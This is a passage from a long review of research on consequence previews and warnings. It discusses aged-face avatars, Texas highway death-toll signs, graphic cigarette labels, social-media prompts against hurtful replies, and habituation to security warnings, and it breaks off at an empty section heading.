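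Students in the virtual-reality group also reported much more progress on their weekly goals than the control group did, by 0.88 standard deviations. The app had no such effect. But the virtual-reality students met weekly with a researcher who helped them set their next goal, so the meetings alone could have produced the difference. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result as an idea to test further.

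Contrary to the remaining predictions, the programme had no significant effect on self-defeating behaviour, consideration of future consequences, goal commitment or monthly goals. It also had no significant effect on the secondary outcomes of self-efficacy, impulsiveness and grades. In Max Planck Research (2025), van Gelder said that participants overall report less short-sighted behaviour, including less crime, but the same article reports that this trial found no change in such behaviour.

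The only large randomised test so far of whether these avatars reduce bad behaviour found that people can feel closer to their future selves without changing how they behave. The sample may partly explain this result. Nine in ten participants were women, and nearly all studied education or psychology, so few of them probably had much bad behaviour to give up. A trial with offenders could turn out differently.

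### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Most of these studies concern prudence, meaning care for one's own later interests, because drinking less or saving more mainly benefits the person who does it. By comparison, pictures of injury and death on cigarette packs and road signs can show harm to the user, to other people or to both.

Caring more about one's future self protects other people only when harming them is also bad for oneself in the long run. Suppose a doctor at an insurer like Cigna saw their own aged face beside a batch of claims. The picture might encourage the doctor to look more closely at the files if they feared a lawsuit, or to sign faster if they were worried about keeping their job until retirement. The doctor would not see the patient in either case.

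Some evidence suggests that the effect extends to behavior that harms others. Participants who cheated on van Gelder's quiz took money from the researchers. Van Gelder and colleagues later noted that such cheating need not have obvious bad consequences for the cheater, which makes prudence a less natural explanation for why the aged face reduced it. Still, participants may have vaguely worried about being caught or not wanted to remember themselves as cheats.

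The Facebook study gives little support for a wider effect. Its survey asked about several acts with a victim, and the averages for hitting people, stealing from them and shoplifting did not change at either school. Theft was already so rare that it could hardly have fallen. Pupils with older avatars reported slightly less damage to other people's property but slightly more cheating on tests.

Other research links honesty to thinking about the future but doesn't show that concern for others is the reason. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012) found that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more likely to lie, make false promises and cheat. In one of their studies, how much people considered future consequences helped explain which negotiating tactics they regarded as unethical. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* (Wu, Cheng and Chiou,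 2017) reports that imagining one's ideal future self made people more willing to wait for larger rewards, which in turn made them less inclined to cheat. Prudence could explain both results, since honesty often serves one's own interests in the long run. But imagining an ideal self may also remind people of their moral standards.

*Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism* provides more direct evidence of concern for others. Participants looked at an aged picture of themselves and wrote about their life in old age. This reduced their prejudice against older people, apparently because they saw more of themselves in older people. But most participants can expect to grow old, so the result gives little reason to expect more sympathy for a stranger whose insurance claim is on the screen.

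An experiment could separate prudence from concern for others by making theft pay off later. Participants would first see either their aged or their current face. They could then accept an honest $5 today or secretly take $20 from another participant. The researchers would vary when the thief gained or lost money:

| What happens to someone who takes the $20 | Effect of the aged face if it increases prudence | Effect if it increases concern for others |
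|---|---|---|
| Receives it today | No change | Less theft |
| Receives it today but loses a $30 payment due in a year | Less theft | Less theft |
| Receives it in a year | More theft | Less theft |

The last row would be the most informative. Someone who cares more about their future self should be more willing to give up $5 now for $20 later, even if getting the $20 means stealing it. If the aged face reduced theft even then, patience could not be the reason, but expected guilt could, because people may choose not to steal so that they won't have a bad memory later. The researchers could also show a third group the victim's face, to find out whether it restrains people more than their own aged face does.

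## Road signs and cigarette labels that show death and injury

Highway signs that count the year's road deaths and cigarette packs that show diseased bodies are consequence previews that governments have tried on millions of people. Both reach people while they are driving or about to smoke, when they can still act differently. The previews are imprecise, because a driver learns how many people have died across the state but not what will happen if she keeps tailgating. Because drivers and smokers may themselves be among the victims, a change in their behaviour could come from prudence as easily as from concern for others.

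### A death toll above the highway

In August 2012 the Texas Department of Transportation began regularly showing death counts on electronic highway signs, with messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped the figures would make people drive more carefully. At least 28 American states have displayed such counts since 2012, according to Hall and Madsen's *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers* (2022).

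A simple comparison of crashes with the message on and off would be misleading. Engineers tend to show the count when they don't need the sign for something urgent, such as a crash alert, so the roads are already safer at those times. Texas's schedule avoids this problem because the state scheduled the count for only one week a month, before a meeting of its transportation commission, and the meeting dates have no obvious connection with how dangerous the roads are.

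Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, used that schedule to study nearly 900 signs up to the end of 2017. For example, they might compare crashes on the stretch of road after a sign between 2 and 3 p.m. on the Thursday of a campaign week with crashes at the same place and hour on the month's other Thursdays. They adjusted for rain and holidays. They also checked that, before the campaign began, the week before a meeting had not been unusually dangerous near the signs. They found no increase in crashes on stretches leading up to a sign, where drivers had not yet seen it, although they could run this check on only about a quarter of the data.

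The version published in *Science*, *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022), reports 1.52% more crashes in campaign weeks within 5 km after a sign and 1.35% more within 10 km. But where Hall and Madsen had records, signs showed the death count for only about 19 minutes of each hour in campaign weeks and about one minute in other weeks, a difference of 30 percentage points. Dividing 1.35% by 0.30 gives an estimated 4.5% increase in crashes while a sign is showing the count, which the paper compares to the effect of raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour.

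Hall and Madsen calculate that the messages cause about 2,600 extra crashes a year in Texas. They also estimate 16 extra deaths, assuming that fatal crashes rise by the same percentage as other crashes. Fatal crashes are too rare to test this assumption, and the data are compatible with a rise or fall of more than 10%.

One of their results is hard to explain. Crashes were 5.9% higher on the Sunday before the campaign week officially began, when only 7–8% of signs displayed the count, according to the available records. If the count caused the whole rise, it must have increased crashes near those signs by more than 70%. Hall and Madsen think their records, which come mostly from 2016 and 2017, understate how often engineers in previous years switched the message on early. They may be right, but something else about those days could also have raised crashes.

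### Larger numbers and busier roads

Hall and Madsen attribute the effect to distraction, because a shocking number takes up attention that drivers need for the road. The best evidence is that the effect varied with the number shown. In campaign weeks, crashes fell when the number was in its lowest quarter and rose by nearly twice as much when it was in its highest quarter. January's signs show the previous year's total, and the count resets each February. The estimated effect dropped by 11 percentage points between those two months, which a gradual change in the weather would not explain. June, July and August did not fit the pattern, which Hall and Madsen tentatively attribute to school holidays and tourists.

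The messages' effect on crashes was worse on more complex roads, by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of complexity, measured by the length of road and lanes after the sign and the amount of traffic. On the simplest roads, the messages seemed to help. Crashes involving several vehicles rose by 1.61%, while single-vehicle crashes did not change significantly. This pattern fits small lapses, such as drifting out of a lane, better than large mistakes, such as driving off the road.

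All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody measured the drivers' attention. Alerts about missing people had no significant effect on crashes, which counts against the idea that any message on a sign is dangerous. But some drivers may have slowed down when they saw the death count and others not, and a wider spread of speeds can also cause crashes. Hall and Madsen had no data on speed, so they could not rule this out. They argue that the effect fades within a few kilometres, so any slowing would have been brief. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they add that driving-simulator studies of billboards and anxiety are consistent with distraction.

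The count could still be worthwhile if it made people drive better afterwards or elsewhere, but Hall and Madsen found no improvement in the days after a campaign week. They also report a rise of about 2% in crashes across the state during campaign weeks. This finding is weaker than it looks because, according to a footnote, the rise comes almost entirely from the week before a meeting having been unusually safe before the campaign existed.

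The result may not hold in other states. Texas has more road deaths than any other state, so its signs show the largest numbers, and a smaller count might do no harm. Still, the study gives reason not to judge a preview by how persuasive it seems. Hall and Madsen cite a survey in which drivers thought death statistics made safety messages more effective, and in Illinois the transport department, the state police and the public health department all supported displaying the statistics.

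### Four weeks with pictures on the pack

Most early experiments on cigarette labels showed people pictures on a computer screen and asked for their reactions. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, pictures did better than text on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention, emotion and the intention to quit. Evidence about their effect on smoking itself was scarce. In 2012 an American appeals court ruled against nine proposed picture warnings, saying that the regulator had not provided "a shred of evidence" that they reduce smoking.

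Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to one of two kinds of label. The smokers brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks. For one group, staff stuck a text warning on the side of each pack, where American packs already had one. For the other, they covered the top half of the front and back with a picture of a health harm and a new text warning.

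| Outcome at the end of the trial | Text warning | Picture warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fear caused by the warning (1–5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Thinking about the harms of smoking (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Intention to quit (1–4) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Cigarettes forgone in the past week | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for the past seven days | 3.8% | 5.7% |

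All the differences are statistically significant except the one in perceived likelihood of harm. The pictures therefore frightened people and prompted some to try to quit, without convincing them that smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. This is encouraging for designers whose users already know an action's consequences but rarely think about them.

The effect on behaviour was small. About one smoker in 17 tried to quit because of the picture labels, and about one in 50 was not smoking at the end of the trial because of them. Smokers reported these results themselves, and those with pictures on their packs could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The picture labels were also larger and more prominent than the text labels, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures.

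### Three months of repackaged cigarettes

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer trial in San Diego of 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. They bought their cigarettes through a website for three months. One group received ordinary American packs, another received plain olive packs with the standard text warning, and a third received packs with Australian picture warnings showing a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby or throat cancer.

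The pictures changed what smokers thought but had no measurable effect on how much they smoked. Smokers who received them came to find their cigarettes less satisfying, and their thoughts about quitting increased more than those of smokers with ordinary packs (by up to 0.60 points against 0.34 on a four-point scale). But both groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no significant difference between them. After three months, 5.5% of the picture group and 4.7% of the ordinary group had not smoked for 30 days, a difference of about one person.

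This is weaker evidence against Brewer's result than it seems. So few people quit that the San Diego data are compatible with anything from a cut of about two-thirds in the odds of quitting to nearly a fourfold increase. The improvement Brewer found is well within that range. Participants also got about half of their cigarettes elsewhere, so they often smoked from packs without the pictures, and people who are not ready to quit are presumably harder to influence. The saliva tests do make the San Diego trial better at detecting overly optimistic answers. The trial shows at least that thinking more about quitting is poor evidence of smoking less.

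*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of the picture group who hid their packs from other people at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% in four weeks. The share did not rise significantly in the other two groups. A month after participants went back to ordinary packs, the effect had disappeared. At 12 months, smoking did not differ significantly between the groups.

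### More recent trials

In *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a randomised trial with 184 Marlboro smokers, picture warnings made no difference to how much people smoked compared with text warnings.

*Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results from 1,029 adults who smoked small cigars. For three weeks, one group saw on-screen mock packs with picture warnings, another saw packs with text warnings, and a third answered questions about their smoking without seeing a pack. Intentions to quit rose most in the picture group. At the end, about 40% of that group said they had tried to quit in the past week, compared with about 30% in each of the others.

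However, the picture group had started ahead, at 24% compared with 16% in the group without warnings. Quit attempts increased significantly more with pictures than with text, but not significantly more than with no warning. Answering daily questions about smoking may itself have led people to try to quit, an effect that a trial comparing pictures only with text would miss.

In a small experiment, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 young people smoke a waterpipe for 45 minutes with a warning on the device and for 45 minutes without one. Using a biological measure, they report lower exposure to toxicants with the warning. This is evidence of an immediate change in behaviour, but two sessions can't show whether it lasts.

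None of these trials isolated concern for other people. The San Diego trial came closest. One of its images showed a baby, and the researchers asked participants how often they thought about the effects of their smoking on others. But each smoker in the picture group could receive all three images, and the researchers combined the answers to that question with answers to one about the smoker's own health.

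### When a vivid preview might help

A preview may work better if the user can act on it at once. A smoker can put the cigarette back, but a driver who reads that 1,669 people have died has no obvious next step. Signs about fog or slippery roads do suggest one, and Hall and Madsen cite studies in which such signs led drivers to slow down. Nobody compared the two kinds of message in one experiment, so it is only an inference that being able to act makes road signs more effective.

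Researchers have tested combining picture warnings on cigarette packs with advice on quitting, with mixed results. *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* (Lambert, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 356 smokers received packs with picture warnings, leaflets on how to quit and the benefits of quitting, both, or neither. After two weeks, only the smokers given both recalled forgoing significantly more cigarettes than those given neither. But the trial's main analysis, which used reports that smokers made during the two weeks, found no added benefit from combining pictures with leaflets.

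The most likely reason for the harm in Texas is that the signs competed with driving for drivers' attention. The comparison of simple and complex roads supports this explanation, but those roads differ in many ways, and the researchers did not vary drivers' workload themselves. If this explanation is right, a preview should be safer on a screen where the user can stop to read it. The insurer's doctor who sees "This batch will leave 50 people with bills" can take a minute over that decision without endangering anyone. A drone pilot in the middle of a strike, like a driver in Texas, is less able to stop and read.

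The evidence on how often people should see a preview is less clear. A pack-a-day smoker could see a label 600 times a month, and the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes a four-country study in which warnings lost some of their effect over time through habituation. In Texas, by contrast, the estimated effect was harmful in all but one year from 2013 to 2017. The three weeks without messages may have kept the count startling, but neither the Texas study nor the cigarette trials tested this by varying the frequency.

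Fear can also lead people to avoid a message. Brinken, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *A Pilot Randomised Trial Investigating the Effects of Including Efficacy Messaging*, note that smokers can respond defensively to warnings, and that in theory more confidence in their ability to quit should reduce this defensiveness. The San Diego trial showed that picture labels cause people to hide their packs, but participants reported only on hiding them from others. The smokers still had to handle the pack whenever they took a cigarette.

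Fear may not have been the main cause. Hiding increased over several weeks, whereas people who simply found the pictures unpleasant would probably have hidden them from the start. Pierce and colleagues suspect that the smokers were reacting to other people's comments. Of the 85 people in the picture group who answered questions about their experience, 26 described family, friends or others nearby recoiling from the pack, and 11 said that other people's interest had put more pressure on them to quit. A preview that appears only on the user's own screen would not create that pressure.

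## Prompts to reconsider before sending a hurtful message

Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and several other platforms have introduced prompts to reconsider a hurtful message before sending it, a form of confirmation friction. Unlike cigarette warnings, which appear on every pack, these prompts can be shown only to writers who seem about to insult someone, because software can check a message before anyone else reads it. Writers can respond at once by changing the message or not sending it, whereas drivers who pass a posted death toll have no such immediate action to take.

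### How the prompt works and where it goes wrong

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a prompt of this kind on Twitter, now called X. When a user clicked "Reply", a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) estimated how likely the draft was to contain threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. If the score passed a threshold, a box showed the writer the draft and asked whether they wanted to review it. The writer could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. Twitter said it wanted to reach people in a "hot state", when they are about to use words they may later regret.

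The classifier may flag a harmless reply or miss a cruel one. Before the trial, Katsaros and colleagues had five annotators judge each of 1,929 flagged replies, and at least three of the five called the reply toxic in 95% of cases. This suggests that few prompts interrupted polite people, although an annotator who saw only two tweets could easily mistake a joke between friends for an insult. They report no similar check on replies that the classifier let through, so their study doesn't show how many insults it missed.

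A prompt can also appear when the writer has no intention of sending the message. *Key to Kindness* (Warner, Strohmayer et al., 2024) describes a phone keyboard that could show a prompt either during typing or after the user pressed "send". The study found that people type "phantom messages" to express anger but never send them. A prompt during typing interrupts these too, and a researcher could wrongly count the abandoned draft as an insult prevented. Twitter avoided this problem by showing its prompt after the user clicked "Reply".

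Finally, the writer can send the reply anyway, disguise the insult, or delete the draft and make the same attack elsewhere.

### Six weeks on Twitter

The Twitter experiment ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021. Users entered it when they first wrote an English-language reply that qualified for a prompt. Katsaros and colleagues randomly assigned half of these 219,052 users to see prompts and the other half to see none.

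People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a reduction of 6.4%. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from replying in general. An advantage of prompting selectively is that harmless replies rarely triggered the prompt, so it could lower the harmful-approval rate while leaving the legitimate-approval rate almost unchanged.

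The researchers also recorded what people did with each prompted reply, and they compared the old and new wording of 100 edited ones. Together, the results imply the following:

| What happened to the reply | Out of every 100 prompted replies |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Revised and less offensive | 8 |
| Revised but equally offensive | 13 |
| Revised and more offensive | 1 |

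People cancelled 9% of prompted replies and revised 22%, and about 37% of the revised replies became less offensive. In total, about 17% of prompted replies were either improved or never sent, and the other 83% were sent at least as offensive as before. The 37% comes from a small sample, but an error of ten percentage points would change the total by only about two points. Outside annotators separately judged 34% of 1,113 edited replies not to be toxic, which gives almost the same total.

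The best-known figures for the prompt make it sound much more effective. Twitter announced that people changed or deleted their replies "over 30%" of the time in the United States and about 47% of the time among Portuguese speakers in Brazil. The American figure matches the experiment's 31%, which combines cancelled replies with all revised ones, including the roughly 14 in every 100 prompted replies that people edited without making them any less offensive. Twitter gave no such breakdown for Brazil. Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, say that 31% of participants edited or deleted their post, but the figure is a share of prompted replies, not of people.

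The 6% reduction is smaller than the 17% one because it covers all the offensive replies users sent, including those that never triggered a prompt. People in the control group each wrote about 2.1 replies that would have qualified for a prompt but sent 6.2 that the classifier rated offensive, so only about a third qualified. Katsaros and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the limit of two prompts per person per day probably accounts for much of it.

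The prompted group wrote about 1.94 qualifying drafts per person. If people improved or abandoned 17% of those, that removed 0.33 offensive replies per person. The group also wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying drafts per person than the control group. Together that makes 0.45 fewer offensive replies per person, close to the 0.40 that the experiment found. On this rough estimate, most of the benefit came at the moment of the prompt, and about a quarter came from people writing fewer such drafts.

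The experiment gives less support to the idea that prompts save people from regret. If prompts prevented regret, users should have deleted fewer tweets after posting them, but deletions did not change. However, any effect on deletions would have been far too small to detect, because users deleted about 18 tweets each during the experiment and prompts led them to cancel fewer than 0.2 replies each.

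### Later tweets, repeated prompts and disguised insults

The prompts seem to have influenced what people wrote afterwards. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion section gives the latter figure as 20%, which contradicts its table.) People may have become more considerate, or they may have learned which words set off the prompt, and the classifier cannot distinguish between the two.

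Other users' replies also became slightly milder. Of the replies to prompted tweets, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for similar tweets in the control group. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that people imitate the tone of a conversation, so stopping one insult can prevent others. The effect is small, and it could also have occurred because the harshest tweets disappeared, leaving only milder ones to answer.

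The response to the prompt faded with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share each time after that, while the share they sent unchanged rose. This is an early sign of habituation, but six weeks is too short to show how far it would go. Most users never saw a second prompt, because 63% wrote only one qualifying reply. Twitter's limit of two prompts a day may also have slowed the decline. Designers of approval prompts for AI agents may not be able to set such a limit.

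People who went on to write five or more qualifying replies cancelled their first as often as people who wrote only one. Even users who regularly insult others may be open to a reminder when it is new.

Some users disguised their swearing instead of removing it. Of the edited replies, 18% masked a swear word with asterisks or another substitute and 9% abbreviated it, so the recipient could still read the insult. The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies for the main result. If it missed the disguised insults, it would have counted them as successes.

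The rough calculation above does not suggest that this happened on a large scale. If the classifier had missed every disguised insult, the expected reduction would have been about 0.57 replies per person, which is further from the observed 0.40. But the calculation is too crude to rule out some inflation. Human annotators could have resolved this by judging a random sample of all replies from both groups, without knowing which group each reply came from.

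### Guidelines and hidden posts on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, has tried several ways to reduce hostility. In 2019 it announced a "Kindness Reminder", much like Twitter's prompt, that appeared before someone posted a potentially hurtful comment and referred them to the community guidelines.

Kim and colleagues tested a less targeted reminder. When a post attracted 70 comments, Nextdoor invited its author to start a separate group on the topic. The researchers randomly chose some of these groups to show new members a single screen with four short guidelines, based on principles such as respect and neutrality. They then measured civility in more than one way:

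| Comments in the new groups | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by another member | 0.33% | 0.72% |
| Uncivil, according to student coders | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Civil, according to student coders | 53.8% | 58.8% |

Members reported less than half as many comments in the groups with guidelines. But the coders, who read 2,000 comments, found no significant difference in incivility, and they found slightly fewer civil comments in the groups with guidelines. An automated word count showed marginally more virtuous language in those groups.

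The drop in reports may reflect a change in readers more than in writers. Readers in the guideline groups had seen the same screen, which may have made them more tolerant of their neighbours or less willing to complain. The report figures also cover only 312 groups and fewer than 200 reported comments, so a few heated groups could account for much of the difference. The guidelines did not make people write more kindly, according to the coders' evidence.

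Nextdoor has also tried to protect readers without asking anything of writers. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, which began in 2022, the platform hid comments that a member had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. This reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because many people had already read a comment before anyone reported it. In the second, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

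Users with a filtered feed did not visit the site more in either trial, and they did not write significantly more or fewer posts and comments, including offensive ones. This counts against the hope that people who see fewer insults will write fewer themselves. However, users without the filter in the first trial saw only about 2.4 offensive comments in a month, so they had little to imitate.

The trials did not test whether writers change when they lose their audience, because the researchers randomised who saw a filtered feed, not whose posts the filter hid, and did not tell the writers. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook that came closer to testing this. People became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed theirs and notified them, but not after Facebook hid their comments without telling them. The notice may explain the difference, although removal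 is also a harsher penalty.

Nextdoor's filter kept nearly all offensive posts out of readers' feeds without changing the writers, while Twitter's appeal to writers removed about one offensive reply in 16. The two figures measure different things on different platforms, and a filter also makes mistakes, which readers may never notice. But the comparison complicates the case for restoring moral proximity, because changing the writer's mind is not the only way to protect readers from insults and may not be the most effective.

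### Delay, rule or recipient

Twitter's prompt interrupted the writer, implied that the reply broke a standard and made the writer reread it. Any of these could have produced the effect, and Katsaros and colleagues tested only one message. Twitter hoped to remind people that a real person would receive the reply, but the prompt showed the writer's own words and did not prominently display the recipient's face or name. Other studies have tried to separate the effects of these features.

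Delay has the most enthusiastic supporters. In *Queueing for Civility* (2025), 93.3% of participants thought that holding comments in a queue would reduce trolling and impulsive remarks, though their opinion isn't evidence that the design works. In *Thinking before posting?* (Van Royen, Poels and colleagues, 2017), 321 adolescents said how likely they were to harass someone online, before and after either seeing one of three messages or just waiting. Their intention to harass fell with every message, but it also fell after the wait alone. Delay could therefore be enough, but some participants might also have given a more respectable answer simply because they were asked the same question twice.

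Warner and colleagues tested delay more directly by having 575 participants write messages in imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. Some prompts locked the keyboard for 30 seconds, while others imposed no wait. All the versions reduced toxicity compared with no prompt. The wait annoyed people, and prompts that appeared during typing without a wait worked better. So a forced delay seems unnecessary once a prompt has alerted the writer to a problem. But even a prompt without a timer interrupts people, which may give them enough time to reconsider.

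A warning can also slow people down without forcing them to wait. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) found that users spent 9% longer drafting a comment when software warned them that the conversation might turn hostile. The extra time shows more effort, but not necessarily kinder comments.

A much larger experiment on Reddit provides evidence that a rule matters. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 communities to write posts with or without a tool that checked drafts against the community's rules. People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, and Reddit's automatic moderator removed 35% fewer. The number of posts still up after three days rose by 5.8%, so the tool stopped bad posts without discouraging good ones.

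Both approval rates show a good result, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing a rule, because the tool could also block a post until the writer fixed it. Many of its rules had nothing to do with hurting people, such as one requiring every title to end in a question mark. People will readily correct a title they got wrong by accident, but someone who means to insult a stranger already knows the message is hurtful.

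*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026) studied a norm without any threat of blocking. The study invited 2,282 Americans to discuss energy and climate on a new app, where the other users were in fact AI bots. Some participants were instructed to ask questions and "spark curiosity", and some of these also saw a "Thought-provoking" button in place of the "Like" button. The curiosity treatments reduced toxicity without a delay or any mention of a victim. Each discussion lasted only 15 minutes, and people may follow instructions more readily in a paid study than on an app they use every day.

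Thought of the victim has had its fairest test after the message was already public. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, used accounts run by researchers to answer xenophobic tweets. Some answers merely disapproved. Others asked the sender to imagine the experience of the people they had attacked, compared it with attacks on the sender, or passed on a story from someone in the group. The experiment covered 2,102 tweets:

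| Answer to the xenophobic tweet | Senders who deleted it |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Disapproval | 6.6% |
| An appeal to the victims' perspective | 8.7% |

The appeals to perspective clearly did better than no reply, while disapproval did not. But none of the three kinds of appeal did significantly better than disapproval, so the experiment cannot show that thinking of the victims adds anything to hearing that one has broken a norm. The appeals also did not significantly reduce xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. Of the 418 replies that the researchers' accounts received, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account. A public reply also exposes the original sender to onlookers, unlike a private prompt.

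A Japanese experiment seems at first to favour thinking about other people before sharing. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, showed 400 users of X invented posts designed to stir up anger between men and women or between older and younger people. Participants said whether they would repost each one. They then saw three pop-ups and said what they would do after each. Among those who had wanted to share:

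| Pop-up | Would still share |
|---|---|
| "Distraction": imagine followers who smile at your posts | 66.3% |
| "Perspective-taking": this post may be intended to provoke emotion | 69.8% |
| Plain box: "Add comment" | 77.9% |

The experiment had no unprompted control group, so it cannot show that any of the pop-ups reduced sharing. The analysis included only people who had first said yes, so any change in their answers had to be away from yes. Some would probably have changed their minds if the researchers had asked again without a pop-up. Turner's study of radiologists had a similar problem, because it repeated only the scans in which the first reading had found something.

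The comparison between pop-ups is sounder, because each participant saw all three in random order. Only the distraction prompt did significantly better than the plain box. But the gap between 66.3% and 77.9% is only about ten decisions, and participants were only saying what they would do. Unlike the plain box, the distraction prompt also included a pie chart of the emotions that the post aroused.

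The labels are also misleading. The perspective-taking prompt asked users to consider why somebody had written the post, not to take a victim's perspective. The distraction prompt did bring other people to mind, but they were the user's own followers, not the group that the post attacked. If it worked, it may have been because users wanted to please their audience. Suzuki and Inaba also did not test the pop-ups on true posts that arouse strong feelings, so the pop-ups' effect on legitimate sharing is unknown.

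General appeals to empathy have done worse. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 Americans about to use an imitation of Facebook. One message asked people to consider others' point of view, and the rest appealed to such things as social norms, reason, calm or reputation. None significantly reduced how often people liked, shared or commented on harmful posts. A message about what other people do raised engagement with the most harmless posts from about 1.7 to 2.8 in every ten, which may help a platform but does not protect victims. The messages appeared only once, before people had seen anything that might make them angry.

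A longer conversation after someone posts a hurtful message also seems to achieve little. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with seven large Reddit communities on a field experiment with 893 people. They invited users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. Toxic behaviour over the next month did not differ significantly between the chatbot group and a control group.

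The results fit the idea that a warning works best while the writer still has the draft open, but none of these experiments varied the timing enough to test this. They also didn't show writers the person they were about to insult. Twitter could have tested whether that matters by adding one group whose prompt included the recipient's profile picture and another whose prompt cited the rule. Without that comparison, the success of Twitter's prompt is evidence that interrupting people at the right moment works, but it provides little evidence about whether they considered anyone else.

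## Why repeated warnings stop being read

Twitter users cancelled a smaller share of replies each time they saw the prompt, and any confirmation step that people see often could weaken in the same way. People approve by reflex for at least three reasons. They get used to the prompt and stop noticing it. They may also notice it but expect no danger, because nearly all the earlier prompts were about something harmless. And approving takes one click, while checking takes time. A new colour may make people notice the prompt again, but it gives them no reason to check if they correctly expect nothing to be wrong.

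### How attention fades

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for a working week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, which appeared four times each among pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker recorded an average of 9.1 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Someone who has read a warning many times may already know what it says, so looking less is not always a mistake. It matters more whether people also make worse decisions.

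Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and had 102 students use it for three weeks. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had quizzed them on the list. Students who always saw the same screen design rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 55% at the end.

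More than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) listed a forbidden permission, so the decline cannot be explained by risky warnings being rare. A second group, with the same task and rewards, saw a screen whose appearance kept changing, and they were still rejecting 76% of the risky apps at the end. Lost attention therefore probably caused at least part of the first group's decline, though those students may also have learned that installing a forbidden app did them no harm, or grown tired of the task. Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky warnings, so their results do not show whether the changing screen also made students reject more safe apps.

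People can be habituated to a new prompt if it looks like an old one. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 variations. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary. The users had chosen a tool that protects privacy, so they probably weren't indifferent to what they were agreeing to. If a designer puts a consequence preview in a standard grey box with an "OK" button, many people may not read it even the first time they see it, however well it is written.

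Habituation may matter less for warnings that people seldom see. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Their reasons for obeying or ignoring a warning varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The survey may have missed some habituation because people are poor at reporting their own inattention, but a simpler explanation is that they saw too few warnings to become habituated. In 2014, most Chrome users saw at most about one warning a month about a site's security certificate.

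### When danger is rare

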